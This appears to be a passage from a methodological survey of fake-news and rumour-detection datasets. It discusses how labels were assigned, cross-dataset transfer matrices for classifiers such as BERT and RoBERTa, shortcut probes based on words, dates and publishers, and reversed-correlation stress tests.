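Dataset makers often take their true examples from a few mainstream outlets. All of ISOT's real articles come from Reuters. CoAID, a dataset about COVID-19, takes its factual articles from nine reliable publishers. Weibo15, a dataset of Chinese social media posts, takes its false examples from posts that users reported as misinformation and treats unannotated posts as factual. In these datasets, somebody examined the texts labeled false, but the texts labeled true got that label because of where they came from.

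The imbalance can also be reversed. QProp, a propaganda dataset, draws on 104 publishers, but all of its propaganda comes from only 10 of them. In either case, a classifier can do well by recognising a few publishers. It may also have trouble with texts that neither route supplies, such as a nurse's accurate but badly spelled post about a vaccine.

### Whether the text is enough to judge

Even a correct label is of limited use if nobody could work it out from the text. Thibault and colleagues asked eight experts to assess 1,230 claims, about 42 from each of 29 datasets. The experts did not decide whether a claim was true. They decided whether an AI system that had only the claim could find out, and chose one of three answers:

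- *Feasible*: the claim has enough context to be settled as it stands. Their example is a claim that Bill Clinton's death was ruled a homicide.
- *Feasible with web search*: something is missing, but a search could supply it. A claim that a law lets people go running during Spain's state of alarm does not identify the law, but the country and subject make it easy to find.
- *Not feasible*: the claim is too vague even for a search. "Cases are going up because testing is going up" depends on a time and place that the claim does not give.

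All eight experts put at least half of the claims outside the first category, as did a language model given the same task on 8,700 claims. Thibault and colleagues set a threshold of 75% feasible claims, which they call generous. Even with search, most datasets fell below it, including LIAR and PHEME. FEVER passed, probably because its Wikipedia-based claims name their subjects.

The judgements are imprecise. Experts who assessed the same claims agreed 77% of the time, and their agreement score after correcting for chance was 0.52. A majority vote is less useful here than usual, because one person who thinks of two contexts that would give a claim different verdicts has shown that it is infeasible, even if two colleagues missed the ambiguity. Thibault and colleagues therefore computed the result both ways when two experts disagreed, and averaged them. Even under the most generous tie-break,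 many datasets had a large share of infeasible claims.

A fact-checker who labels a vague claim knows who said it and has seen the video or read the speech. In one LIAR-New example, PolitiFact rated a statement false because it accompanied a fake video, though the statement does not mention the video and would be true by itself. A text-only classifier receives only the statement but is scored against a verdict on the statement and the video.

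This limits how much of a score can reflect truth. Suppose that the text alone settles half the claims in a dataset, and that 60% of the other half are false, with nothing in their wording to separate the false ones from the true ones. A system that knew every relevant fact would get the first half right and should label everything in the second half false. Its accuracy would be

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8$$

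If a text-only classifier scores 90% on such a dataset, the ten points above 80% must come from regularities in how the dataset's makers collected or labelled the texts. A score below 80% may also depend on these regularities, since a small fine-tuned encoder knows far less than this imaginary system.

Feasibility seems to matter for performance across datasets. Thibault and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between a dataset's share of feasible claims and the macro-F1 of a language model with web search. Within a dataset, a claim's feasibility barely helped to predict whether the model would get it right.

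Longer texts are easier to assess. The same kind of language model rated claims from nine paragraph datasets as feasible to assess more often than single claims, probably because articles usually name the people, dates and places involved. Human experts did not repeat this part of the study. Limiting the input to 128 word pieces may remove much of the advantage of longer texts.

### Features that predict the labels

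If misinformation had a common style, the same features should predict the label in different datasets. Merenda and Gómez Pérez provide data on this for nine tasks, the ones Lee and colleagues used for their shared model. They ran rule-based language tools over every text to score emotions, behavioural traits, hate speech, extremist narratives, sentiment and style. For each task, they then tested whether each feature correlates with the label and kept those with a p-value of at most 0.05. These are the strongest emotional and stylistic features they list:

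| Task | Texts | Emotions | Sentiment | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASIL, bias | 7,959 | worry, shame, offence | all three scores | two readability indexes, adjectives |
| BuzzFeed-Webis, fake news | 1,604 | worry, satisfaction, hatred | all three scores | three readability indexes |
| PHEME, rumours | 1,685 | surprise, disappointment, hatred | all three scores | three readability indexes |
| Clickbait Challenge | 19,038 | surprise, happiness, amusement | all three scores | three readability indexes |
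| PropagandaTC | 1,594 | hatred, disgust, offence | negative, overall | three readability indexes |
| PolitiFact, fake articles | 202 | surprise, hatred | negative | auxiliary verbs, commas, quotation marks |
| BuzzFeed, fake titles | 170 | none | none | colons, exclamation marks, number of sentences |
| CovidTwitter, check-worthiness | 504 | none | none | one readability index, capitals, sentence length |
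| CovidTwitter, falsehood | 260 | anger, anxiety, worry | none | number of word pieces, emoticons, one readability index |

No emotion or sentiment score predicts the label in all nine tasks. Hatred predicts it in four, more than any other emotion, while surprise and worry each do so in three. Negative sentiment predicts it in six. Merenda and Gómez Pérez list only the top three style features per task, so a readability index could be significant in every task without always being listed. That would mean little without knowing whether the index goes with the positive or the negative class, which the published p-values do not show for any feature. In PHEME, the direction would also need reversing, because the positive class there is probably the *true* rumours.

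Merenda and Gómez Pérez conclude that most tasks can be represented by features that social scientists associate with misinformation, such as negative and emotional language. Part of their evidence is that the average score is negative for all nine datasets. However, these averages include the reliable texts, so they mostly reflect what a dataset is about. For example, "violence" makes up 55% of the behavioural traits found in PHEME, whose rumours, including the true ones, are about events such as a hostage crisis and violent unrest.

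The p-values also need care, because they depend heavily on the size of the dataset. For a correlation $r$ across $n$ texts, the test statistic is

$$F = \frac{r^2}{1-r^2}\,(n-2)$$

With the 19,038 clickbait texts, a correlation of 0.014 between a feature and the labels is enough to reach p = 0.05, although such a feature explains only 0.02% of the variation in the labels. With the 170 BuzzFeed titles, the correlation must be at least 0.15. A feature may therefore fail to reach significance in a smaller task only because there are too few texts, and may reach it in a larger one even though it is useless for classification.

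Merenda and Gómez Pérez also tested many features on every task and applied the 0.05 cutoff to each without correcting for the number of tests. If 100 features had no relation to a label, about five would pass by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cutoff by the number of tests, which gives 0.0005 for 100 features. The four p-values for hatred are between 0.01 and 0.04, so none would pass after a correction for even 20 tests. The three for surprise all round to 0.00 and may pass. Many of the readability and sentiment results also round to 0.00, so the differences between datasets are unlikely to be due to chance alone, but individual entries in the emotion column are weak evidence.

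### A checklist for two datasets

Before training on one dataset and applying the classifier to another, it is worth doing the following for both:

1. Write down what received the label and what text the classifier will read. If these differ, as with publisher labels on articles, note it.
2. Count word pieces per text, separately for each class. Report the median and the share of texts over the limit. *BanglaMamba* (2026), a study of Bangla fake news, splits its test set at 512 word pieces so that the scores for complete and truncated articles can be compared.
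3. Find out who chose the texts and who labelled them, for each class separately. If the false texts come from fact-checkers and the true ones from newspapers, the classes differ in more than truth.
4. List the publishers in each class and the share of texts from the largest few.
5. Read 50 random texts per dataset without their metadata, and count how many you could settle from the text alone, with a search, or not at all.
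6. Compute the correlation of a few simple features, such as length, sentiment and punctuation, with the label. Compare the sign and size between datasets, and ignore p-values that nobody has corrected.

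## Testing a classifier on a dataset it was not trained on

Label rules and word counts can warn a researcher that a classifier will transfer badly, but only a cross-dataset test measures how badly. With several datasets, the scores form a matrix. Let $S_{ij}$ be the score of the classifier trained on dataset $i$ and tested on dataset $j$. The diagonal cells $S_{ii}$ are ordinary benchmark scores, and all the others are cross-dataset scores. To fill the matrix:

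1. Align the labels. Decide which of each dataset's original labels count as misinformation, and check which number stands for that class in each file. If one dataset has a class that another lacks, drop it or decide how to count it.
2. Fix the unit, so that every classifier reads the same kind of text with the same length limit.
3. Remove texts that appear in more than one dataset. Hoy and Koulouri (2022), in *Exploring the Generalisability of Fake News Detection Models*, point out that the data-sharing site Kaggle hosts ISOT under a second name, and that some datasets contain parts of others.
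4. Train one classifier on each dataset, with the same encoder and settings. Repeat this with several random seeds, and choose settings using only the source's own validation texts.
5. Score every classifier on every test set.
6. Compare each cross-dataset score with two reference scores on the same target: the score of a constant predictor, and $S_{jj}$, the score of a classifier trained on the target.

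Many studies leave out at least one of these reference scores. Haroon recommends that researchers report the drop from the source score, $S_{ii} - S_{ij}$, as a standard diagnostic. The drop is easy to compute but can mislead if the source score is low. In *Evaluating the generalisability of neural rumour verification models*, Kochkina, Hossain and colleagues (2023) trained BERT on PHEME to sort tweets into true, false, unverified and non-rumour. Its macro-F1 was 0.336 on PHEME events it had not seen and 0.327 on Twitter15, another set of labelled tweets, a drop of about one point. BERT trained on Twitter15 scored 54 points higher on that dataset, at 0.865. The PHEME classifier transferred poorly, and its drop was small only because its source score was already low.

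### Five rumour datasets

Researchers were already reporting close to 90% accuracy on single rumour datasets when Ni, Li and Kao (2021), in *True or False*, fine-tuned BERT on each of five datasets and scored each resulting classifier on all five. They used 742 tweets from Twitter15, 410 from Twitter16 and 5,802 from PHEME, plus 22,140 headlines checked by the site GossipCop and 1,056 by PolitiFact. Each text was limited to 50 word pieces. The last row below, which is not from their paper, gives the macro-F1 of always choosing the majority label, calculated from the class shares they list.

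| Trained on | Twitter15 | Twitter16 | PHEME | GossipCop | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | **89.6** | 60.6 | 38.5 | 50.3 | 43.4 |
| Twitter16 | 47.7 | **91.1** | 40.5 | 24.2 | 28.9 |
| PHEME | 45.7 | 25.8 | **84.3** | 50.9 | 56.3 |
| GossipCop | 43.4 | 47.1 | 44.3 | **81.6** | 57.9 |
| PolitiFact | 37.3 | 32.7 | 47.5 | 37.5 | **86.4** |
| Constant predictor | 33.4 | 33.3 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 37.1 |

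Scores average 86.6 when the training and test data come from the same dataset, and 43.0 across the other 20 train-test pairs. The best transfer is from Twitter15 to Twitter16, at 60.6, while the reverse reaches only 47.7. The Twitter16 test set has only about 123 tweets, so chance can move a score there by eight or nine points either way.

Ni and colleagues conclude that the classifiers do worse than random prediction on datasets they were not trained on. Whether that is right depends on which F1 the matrix contains, which they don't specify. It is probably macro-F1. The macro-F1 calculated from the precision and recall they report for the diagonal cells is 83.7 for PHEME, 82.8 for GossipCop and 86.4 for PolitiFact, close to the values in those cells. The F1 of the "false" class alone is lower, at 78.7, 73.4 and 83.5.

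On that reading, 14 of the 20 cross-dataset scores beat the constant predictor, but only five beat the 50 that random guessing can reach. If the same numbers were F1 scores for the "false" class, a classifier that always answers "false" would score 66.5 on Twitter15, 66.7 on Twitter16, 50.7 on PHEME, 38.8 on GossipCop and 58.1 on PolitiFact. Only two of the 20 scores would beat it. A score of 45 on PHEME therefore beats a constant predictor on the first reading but not on the second. MCC avoids this problem, so it is worth reporting a second matrix of MCC scores.

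The lowest macro-F1 scores in the table came from the Twitter16 classifier, which scored 24.2 on GossipCop and 28.9 on PolitiFact. Always answering "false" would score 19.4 and 29.0, so the classifier probably labeled almost everything false.

The matrix also misaligns labels. Ni and colleagues treat the PHEME classes as true and false, but Kochkina and colleagues point out that they are really non-rumours and rumours. A PHEME rumour can be true, so in the eight cross-dataset cells that involve PHEME, the training and test labels answer different questions. The other 12 cells average 42.6, so the mistake explains almost none of the overall drop.

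Ni and colleagues also infer that more training data helps, since the classifier trained on GossipCop, the largest dataset, did best on average. This inference seems weak to me. It rests on five data points, and the classifier trained on Twitter15, which is thirty times smaller, has the same average of 48.2 across the other four datasets.

### Pairs of opposite statements

Ni and colleagues then tested whether the rumours in these datasets were too hard to classify. Four graduate students wrote more than 500 common-sense statements in opposing pairs, such as "Human blood is generally blue" and "Human blood is generally red". Ten people classified them, and the team discarded any statement that more than two people got wrong. That left 100 false statements and their 100 true counterparts. The five classifiers scored between 48% and 52% accuracy on them.

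The classifiers behaved differently despite their similar accuracies. The precision and recall of the Twitter16 classifier imply that it labelled 198 of the 200 statements false, including every true one. The PHEME and GossipCop classifiers labelled most statements true.

To expose this, Ni and colleagues propose a paired test, in which a classifier gets credit only if it labels both statements in a pair correctly. A classifier that always gives the same label gets 50% of individual statements right but 0% of pairs, and random guessing gets 25% of pairs. They illustrate the test with an invented example and do not report paired scores for the five classifiers. Their other results imply that the Twitter16 classifier must score 0%, and that the Twitter15 and PolitiFact classifiers can score at most 25%, since each got 25 of the true statements right.

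This is good evidence that the classifiers do not detect whether a claim is true. It is weaker evidence about transfer between news datasets, because fine-tuning on a few hundred tweets about news events does little to train a network to use any information it encodes about blood or penguins.

### Constant predictors in a nine-dataset matrix

In *Evaluating Generalizability of Fine-Tuned Models for Fake News Detection*, Suprem and Pu (2022) made a larger matrix from nine datasets, mostly about COVID-19. They started with an encoder pretrained on COVID-19 tweets and trained only the head, everything except the embedding layer, or the whole model. When they trained the whole model, scores averaged 0.86 on the dataset used for training and 0.55 across the 72 pairings of different training and test datasets.

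Suprem and Pu do not give a constant predictor's scores, but their matrices reveal them by accident. In the version with a frozen embedding layer, the classifiers trained on two different datasets have identical scores on all nine test sets. A third classifier, trained on the tweet dataset CMU-MisCOV19, has exactly one minus those scores on all nine:

| Test set | First two classifiers | CMU-MisCOV19 classifier |
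|---|---|---|
| CoAID | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| COVID-19 rumour posts | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Hydroxychloroquine tweets | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| CMU-MisCOV19 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Probably the first two gave every text one label, the third gave every text the other, and the scores are accuracies. (Suprem and Pu use both "accuracy" and "f1" for them.) The CMU-MisCOV19 classifier has the same nine scores when the whole network is trained, so it probably learned nothing there either. Still, its 0.83 on CoAID is one of the highest cross-dataset scores in that matrix.

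If the larger number in each pair is the accuracy of always choosing the majority label, that accuracy averages 0.59 across the nine datasets, which is higher than the average cross-dataset score of 0.55. Only 20 of the 72 cross-dataset scores beat the majority-label accuracy for their target dataset, and only nine beat it by ten points or more.

The average cross-dataset score rose from 0.50 when only the classification head was trained to 0.55 when the whole encoder was trained too. Some individual scores fell sharply, however, and Suprem and Pu warn that fine-tuning the whole encoder can reduce generalisation.

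### Labels that do not line up

Hoy and Koulouri chose four datasets of full political articles, three of which focus on the 2016 US election, so that topic and period would differ as little as possible. They combined five ways of turning text into numbers with six learning algorithms and averaged the accuracy of the resulting 30 classifiers:

| Trained on | Same dataset | Other three datasets |
|---|---|---|
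| ISOT | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Kaggle Fake or Real | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Kaggle Fake News Competition | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| FakeNewsNet | 0.54 | 0.54 |

All four datasets are close to balanced, so a classifier that always predicts the same label scores about 0.5. The FakeNewsNet classifiers show no drop on the other datasets because they barely beat chance on their own dataset of 422 articles.

The 0.36 is odd because a classifier that has learned nothing useful should score near 0.5, and one that scores well below that has to be systematically wrong. Hoy and Koulouri listed the words that pushed a classifier towards each label. "Hillary", "October" and "2016" pointed to fake news in Kaggle Fake or Real, but to real news in the Competition data. "Mr", "Ms" and "York" pointed to fake news in the Competition data, which is strange, since "Mr" and "Ms" are New York Times house style. One explanation is that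 Hoy and Koulouri, who take 0 to mean fake and 1 to mean true, read the label codes backwards. If so, the 0.36 becomes 0.64, the best transfer in the study. But "Breitbart" also pointed to fake news, which they take as a sign that some of the fake articles came from that site, so the keywords do not show which reading of the labels is correct.

Reversed labels would also change one of their conclusions. They found that classifiers using 34 counts of style and punctuation lost less accuracy than those using word-based features when tested on the Competition data. If the labels are reversed, the style and punctuation counts transferred worst.

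Kochkina and colleagues built COVID-RV, a set of 775 Twitter conversations about 62 false claims, in which a tweet that agrees with a claim is labelled false and a tweet that disagrees is labelled true. Most of their classifiers could also predict "unverified" or "non-rumour", which is always wrong on COVID-RV because it lacks those classes. One classifier had an accuracy of zero because it gave every conversation one of those two labels. Kochkina and colleagues kept the extra classes to imitate someone applying a ready-made model, and they report that a two-class version led to the same conclusions.

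On COVID-RV, none of the seven models, with any of the six choices of training data, beat the macro-F1 of 0.285 that comes from always answering "true". One matched that score because it answered "true" every time. Always answering "false", the more common label in the dataset, would score about 0.38.

The classifier that does best on the dataset it was trained on may not do best on another. On Twitter15, BERT had the highest macro-F1 (0.865) and branchLSTM, an older network that also reads the replies to a tweet, had the lowest (0.597). When tested on PHEME after training on Twitter15, branchLSTM had the highest (0.244) and BERT the lowest (0.157). Always answering "non-rumour" on PHEME scores about 0.19.

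### New events and publishers within one dataset

Splitting a single dataset by event or publisher is a useful intermediate test. Pelrine and colleagues trained nine encoders to classify rumours from the five largest events in PHEME as true, false or unverified. With a random split, RoBERTa had a macro-F1 of 87.7. When they trained on four events and tested on the fifth, the Charlie Hebdo attack, its score fell to 29.0. Randomly guessing the three labels in proportion to their frequency gives about 33. BERT-Tiny, the smallest encoder, scored highest on the unseen event, with 36.5, although it had been among the weakest on the random split. They ran the unseen-event test only once per encoder, so that ranking is not very reliable.

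Pelrine and colleagues describe a spectrum of how far a classifier must generalise, from labelling new posts about a topic it has trained on, such as 5G conspiracy theories, to labelling posts about an event that has only just happened. The language models they tested were excellent at the first task and poor at the second.

If random splits overstate how well a classifier does on new events, they also inflate the diagonal of a cross-dataset matrix, which shows how each classifier scores on the dataset it was trained on. Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023), in *It's about Time*, re-tested models on four rumour benchmarks, training on older posts and testing on newer ones. They found that random splits can significantly overestimate performance for every dataset and model. It therefore makes sense to split each dataset by date or event before calculating the diagonal scores.

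In *Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification*, Bozarth and Budak (2020) tested five published classifiers on two news collections labeled using Media Bias/Fact Check. They compared three kinds of test data: random folds, articles from later dates, and articles from websites missing from the training data. Although they first removed the names of news sites from the articles, the classifiers still did significantly better with random folds than on unseen websites. A sixth classifier, which used features of a page's HTML code, had a published accuracy of 0.86 with random folds but reached only 0.75 on unseen websites. They excluded it from the comparison, partly because of overfitting.

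In one study, all five classifiers wrongly flagged right-leaning mainstream sites more often than other credible sites, and articles from small credible sites more often than those from large ones. An average score on a target dataset can hide errors like these, so false positives are worth breaking down by publisher where the data allow it.

### Two datasets of biased sentences

Sentence-level media bias provides a more recent test, with two datasets that seem to share a task. BABE contains 3,700 sentences from 14 US news outlets, and experts labelled each one as biased or not. Fahs, Berjawi and Khatoun (2026), in *Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection*, fine-tuned four encoders on BABE and tested them on BASIL, counting a BASIL sentence as biased if it contained at least one marked passage. These are the macro-F1 scores:

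| Encoder | BABE | BASIL | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.85 | 0.70 | 15 |
| BERT | 0.78 | 0.61 | 17 |
| DistilBERT | 0.78 | 0.62 | 16 |
| DeBERTaV3 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 21 |

About 20% of BASIL's sentences are biased, so always answering "not biased" scores 0.44. RoBERTa scores well above that, and DeBERTaV3 scores ten points higher than RoBERTa. The encoders rank in nearly the same order on both datasets, unlike in the rumour experiments. Fahs and colleagues used one split and one seed, and they advise against reading much into differences of a point or two.

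The loss is much smaller than in the rumour matrix, but the two datasets still define bias differently. BABE's labels target slanted wording, which accounts for only 28% of the marked passages in BASIL. If passages correspond roughly to sentences, a classifier that flagged every BASIL sentence with slanted wording and nothing else would find 28% of the biased sentences with no false alarms, for a macro-F1 of about 0.68. RoBERTa already scores around that level, at 0.70, so a better detector of slanted wording might not score any higher.

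Fahs and colleagues did not train a classifier on BASIL, so their results lack the reference score $S_{jj}$. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the drop is due to BASIL being harder for any classifier. They are careful not to attribute the drop to a change of topic alone.

### Pairs that transfer well

The drop in performance on a new dataset varies a lot between studies. In *Cross-Domain Failures of Fake News Detection*, Janicka, Pszona and Wawer (2019) found that performance fell by 20% across four English corpora. *An Exploration of Features to Improve the Generalisability of Fake News Detection* (2025) describes an experiment by Alnabhan and Branco in which accuracy fell by about 30% from roughly 99%.

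The best pair in Suprem and Pu's matrix is the full articles and the titles from one Kaggle collection about COVID-19. A classifier trained on the articles scored 0.86 on the titles, and one trained on the titles scored 0.71 on the articles, where a constant predictor gets 0.52. The two datasets share their topic, period, sources and label rule, and differ only in whether the text is an article or a title. Transfer can still fail between datasets with a common origin. In a second collection of COVID-19 articles and titles, the classifier trained on titles scored 0.43 on the articles, the same as always predicting the minority label.

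Classifiers also did well on some pairs of datasets with different makers. One trained on COVID-19 rumour posts scored 0.81 on the second collection's titles, and one trained on CoAID scored 0.79 on its articles, against 0.57 for a constant predictor. Suprem and Pu measured each pair's overlap by counting the training texts whose nearest neighbour, in the encoder's embeddings, was in the other dataset. For fully fine-tuned classifiers, accuracy rose with this overlap. Kochkina and colleagues compared word frequencies and similarly found that accuracy was lower when two datasets differed more in vocabulary, with a correlation of −0.76.

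Suprem and Pu use overlap to decide when a classifier should abstain. Their method withholds a label when a text is far from the training texts, or when most of the nearest training texts have a different label from the predicted one. With this rule, the CoAID classifier's score on the second collection's articles rose from 0.79 to 0.94. Their results tables do not give the share of texts left unlabeled, and a classifier can score very high by labeling only the easy cases.

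The highest recent cross-dataset figures come from *E-CaTCH* (2025), which introduces a model that reads both images and text and groups posts by event. When trained on Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts, the model was 88.2% accurate on a dataset about India and 87.8% accurate on one about COVID-19. When trained on those datasets and tested on Fakeddit, it was 89.5% and 89.1% accurate, respectively. The paper reports only accuracy for these tests and doesn't include a constant predictor for comparison. On a dataset like CoAID, a classifier that gives every item the same label would score 83%. The results may still reflect real transfer, since the model uses more than the wording of a post.

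## Finding out why the score fell

A cross-dataset test shows how much a classifier's score drops, but not why. The classifier may have learned shortcuts in the source dataset. The target dataset may also have different publishers, topics, class proportions, or labeling rules. These causes need different remedies. Masking publishers' names, for example, helps against a shortcut but not when the two datasets define misinformation differently. Many of the tests below need only the source dataset, so researchers can run them before choosing a target.

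### Predicting the labels from almost nothing

If forty common words or a date are enough to predict a dataset's labels, a classifier trained on that dataset has an easy shortcut. Thibault and colleagues ran this check on their collection:

1. Remove stop words, such as "the" and "of", and list the 40 most frequent words that remain in the dataset.
2. Train a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict true or false from those words alone. They limited each tree to a depth of 20.
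3. Compare its macro-F1 with that of random guessing in proportion to the class shares, which is about 50%.

For the date check, they gave the forest only the number of days since the earliest text. For tweet datasets they could use the first three digits of the tweet's ID number, which depend on when the tweet went up. They flagged these datasets:

| Check | Claim datasets | Article datasets |
|---|---|---|
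| 40 commonest words | CoAID, IFND, MM-COVID, TruthSeeker2023, Twitter15, Twitter16 | BanFakeNews, BenjaminPoliticalNews, Celebrity, CT-FAN, ISOT, TI-CNN |
| Date | Twitter15 and Twitter16 (extreme), MediaEval and Rumors (milder) | BanFakeNews, ISOT, TI-CNN |

Their overview also marks ClaimsKG, FibVID and X-Fact as failing the date check.

In TruthSeeker2023, nearly every tweet that mentions a politician is labelled false, though labels vary more for tweets about Trump. Tweets containing "Michigan" or "pfizer" are always labelled false, and those containing "marijuana" or "wealth" are always labelled true. This is probably because of how the dataset's makers collected the tweets. They took about 1,400 claims from PolitiFact, searched Twitter for each claim's keywords, and labelled the resulting 180,000 tweets based on the matching claim. Each claim has about 130 tweets on average, which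 use similar words and usually have the same label. A random split puts tweets about one claim in both the training and test sets, so a classifier only has to recognise the claim. Splitting by claim would prevent this.

Dates predict labels when a dataset's makers collected the two classes at different times. Text classifiers usually don't get the date as an input, but the text they do get contains names and events tied to particular weeks.

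A flagged dataset contains a shortcut, but a given classifier may not use it. A pass is weak evidence that a dataset has no shortcuts, because the checks cover only common words or dates, and most datasets have no dates to check. The word check is especially weak for a dataset like FakeCovid, where fewer than 1% of about 5,200 claims are true. That leaves the forest only about 45 true claims to learn from, so it could score near 50% even if the words did predict the labels.

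A linear model that counts words is a useful second probe. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, suggest comparing its score with a large encoder's and reading its most heavily weighted words. If the scores are close and the words are irrelevant to the task, that suggests the dataset rewards surface features. On r/Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts, the linear model was 86.9% accurate and the published BERT model 86.4%. The linear model's most heavily weighted words included "psbattle" and "mrw", which are conventions of particular Reddit forums.

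Zhou and colleagues also ran the probe on FakeNewsNet, which combines the GossipCop and PolitiFact articles. The linear model reached about 78% accuracy from titles alone, and BERT reached 81% with the whole article. Celebrity names such as "pitt" and "jenner" predicted unreliable news, while "season" and "awards" predicted reliable news. Zhou and colleagues attribute this pattern to fact-checkers' choice of stories, and the word lists support that explanation. The accuracies are harder to interpret because about 75% of FakeNewsNet's items are reliable. If the experiment kept that class balance, always predicting "reliable" would score about 75%, and neither model learned much.

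### Finding the words a classifier relies on

Ni and colleagues went from the dataset to the trained classifier. An encoder gives each word an attention weight, which controls how much that word contributes to the output. They searched for words that received on average at least 80% of the attention in the tweets containing them and that occurred in at least 5% of all tweets. Three words met both conditions:

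| Dataset | Word | Average attention weight | Share of tweets | Label it pushes towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | Obama | 0.95 | 5.4% | false |
| Twitter15 | Paul | 0.92 | 11.2% | true |
| Twitter16 | Obama | 0.96 | 5.0% | false |
| Twitter16 | Sydney | 0.89 | 11.7% | true |

"Paul" refers to the actor Paul Walker, whose death many of these tweets discuss, and "Sydney" refers to the café siege there. More than 90% of the tweets with "Obama" are labelled false. The datasets cover so few events that a classifier can use a name to predict the label.

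High attention does not prove that a word determines the predicted label, so Ni and colleagues also reversed the meaning and label of every test tweet containing one of these words. For example, they changed "Obama says" to "Obama does not say" and the label from false to true. Accuracy fell from 89.7% to 73.1% on Twitter15 and from 91.1% to 68.6% on Twitter16.

The drop on Twitter15 is about what one would expect from a classifier that relies only on the clue word. The test set has about 223 tweets, and the classifier got 37 fewer right after the edits. "Obama" and "Paul" together occur in 16.6% of tweets, which also comes to 37 in the test set. So the classifier probably got nearly all of these right before the edits and nearly all wrong afterwards. On Twitter16 it got 28 fewer right out of 124, somewhat more than the 21 expected from how often the clue words occur, perhaps because the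 test set contained more of these tweets than expected.

Some of the reversed labels are debatable. One tweet mourns the driver who died with Paul Walker and "that no one cares about". The edited version says many people care about him and is labelled false, but neither version is much of a factual claim. A simpler edit avoids this problem. The Twitter15 classifier labelled "Human blood is generally blue" false, but labelled it true when Ni and colleagues added "in Sydney".

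### Keeping publishers apart

When labels come from publishers, a classifier can learn to recognize an article's publisher and predict the label from that. Zhou and colleagues tested this on the 2018 edition of NELA, a series of large news collections, using Media Bias/Fact Check's rating of each website as the label for its articles. They randomly assigned each website, along with its articles, to the training, validation or test set, and averaged the results over five such splits.

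They also ran a control with the ordinary random split. They shuffled the labels among the websites, so that a site's label was the same for all its articles but had nothing to do with reliability. A classifier can do well on this task only by memorising sites. Always giving the same label scores 50% in every column below:

| Classifier | Input | Random split | Unseen websites | Random split, shuffled site labels |
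|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | title | 77.5% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| RoBERTa | title | 85.2% | 70.4% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa | title and article | 96.9% | 80.4% | 95.0% |

When its input includes the article text, RoBERTa does almost as well with meaningless labels as with real ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models bypass the real task and memorise sites instead. I think this goes a little too far. The control shows that memorising sites is enough for a high score, but the classifier trained on real labels still scores 80.4% on websites it never trained on. That is 30 points above chance, compared with 47 on the random split.

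Similarity between websites could still explain part of those 30 points. For each test site, Zhou and colleagues compared the distance to the nearest training site with the same label and the distance to the nearest one with the opposite label. The same-label distance was much smaller, relative to the opposite-label distance, for the ten sites that RoBERTa classified best than for the ten it classified worst. The comparison is partly circular because the distances come from RoBERTa's own representations, which training had arranged by label. A fairer version would use an encoder not fine-tuned on reliability.

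The article-reading RoBERTa scored from below 60% to above 90% across the five website splits, with a standard deviation of 12 points. A single publisher split can therefore make a classifier look almost useless or the task look almost solved, so it is worth running at least five. The classifier was also less accurate at rating whole websites with fewer than 100 articles. That group would usually include newly launched sites, which no existing list covers.

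### Changing the facts but not the style

Xiao and Mayer tested whether a classifier can detect false articles. They replicated a neural network that Nasir and colleagues had published in 2021, which was 99.5% accurate on ISOT. On FA-KES, 804 articles about the war in Syria, it was 52.1% accurate, slightly worse than always answering "true".

The researchers then collected 100 recent true articles each from Reuters and the New York Times. In half of each set, they changed names, negated verbs or altered statistics to make the articles false without changing their tone. The classifier correctly labelled 73% of the original Reuters articles and 67% of the original Times articles. On the half-edited sets, its accuracy was 50.7% for Reuters and 49.2% for the Times.

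Any classifier that ignores the edits will score about 50% on such a set. If it labels a share $t$ of the articles in each half true, it gets $t$ of the unedited half right and $1-t$ of the edited half, which averages to 50%. The result is therefore good evidence that the classifier does not check facts, but much weaker evidence that Reuters' house style caused its errors, even though all of ISOT's true articles come from Reuters. A classifier that treated Reuters prose as true should have labelled nearly all the original Reuters articles true, and the difference between 73% and 67% is not statistically significant.

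The published error rates do not settle the question either. On the half-edited Times set, the classifier labelled 71% of the true articles and 74% of the false ones as true, which is what one would expect if it ignored the edits. On the half-edited Reuters set, it reportedly labelled all 50 true (unedited) articles as false. But those 50 came from the 100 original Reuters articles, and it labelled only 27 of the 100 as false. At least one of these figures must be wrong, unless the excerpts or the classifier changed between the two tests.

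A researcher could test directly for a house-style shortcut by running the classifier on true articles from many outlets and comparing the false alarm rates. If the classifier relies on Reuters style, the rate should be low for Reuters and higher for outlets whose prose is less like that of Reuters.

### Reversing a correlation on purpose

The tests so far look for shortcuts that already exist in a dataset. *Truth over Tricks* describes a stress test of how readily a classifier adopts a shortcut when the training data offer one. For sentiment, it works like this:

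1. A separate model labels each text in the dataset as positive or negative.
2. The training set contains only, say, negative misinformation and positive real news.
3. The test set contains only the opposite pairs, positive misinformation and negative real news.
4. For comparison, a second classifier learns from a random training set of the same size.

A classifier that used nothing but sentiment would get every test text wrong. The same procedure works for writing style, topic and perplexity, which measures how surprising a text's wording is to a language model. These are accuracies for a frozen DeBERTa encoder with a small trained network on top, first with random and then with reversed training data:

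| Dataset | Sentiment | Style | Topic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHEME | 89.7 → 31.0 | 85.4 → 70.7 | 79.7 → 64.1 | 82.5 → 42.1 |
| Twitter15 | 85.0 → 35.0 | 90.6 → 62.5 | 73.9 → 47.8 | 80.8 → 30.8 |
| GossipCop | 47.6 → 57.1 | 82.5 → 70.0 | 88.2 → 85.3 | 79.1 → 25.6 |
| AntiVax (vaccine tweets) | 96.1 → 90.2 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 92.7 → 87.3 |
| COCO (COVID-19 conspiracy tweets) | 82.0 → 66.0 | 50.0 → 100 | 84.1 → 81.8 | 87.0 → 45.7 |

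Scores on PHEME and Twitter15 fall under all four reversals, while the score on AntiVax barely changes. One plausible reason is that the AntiVax labels are easy to predict from other features of the wording, so the classifier relies less on sentiment or perplexity.

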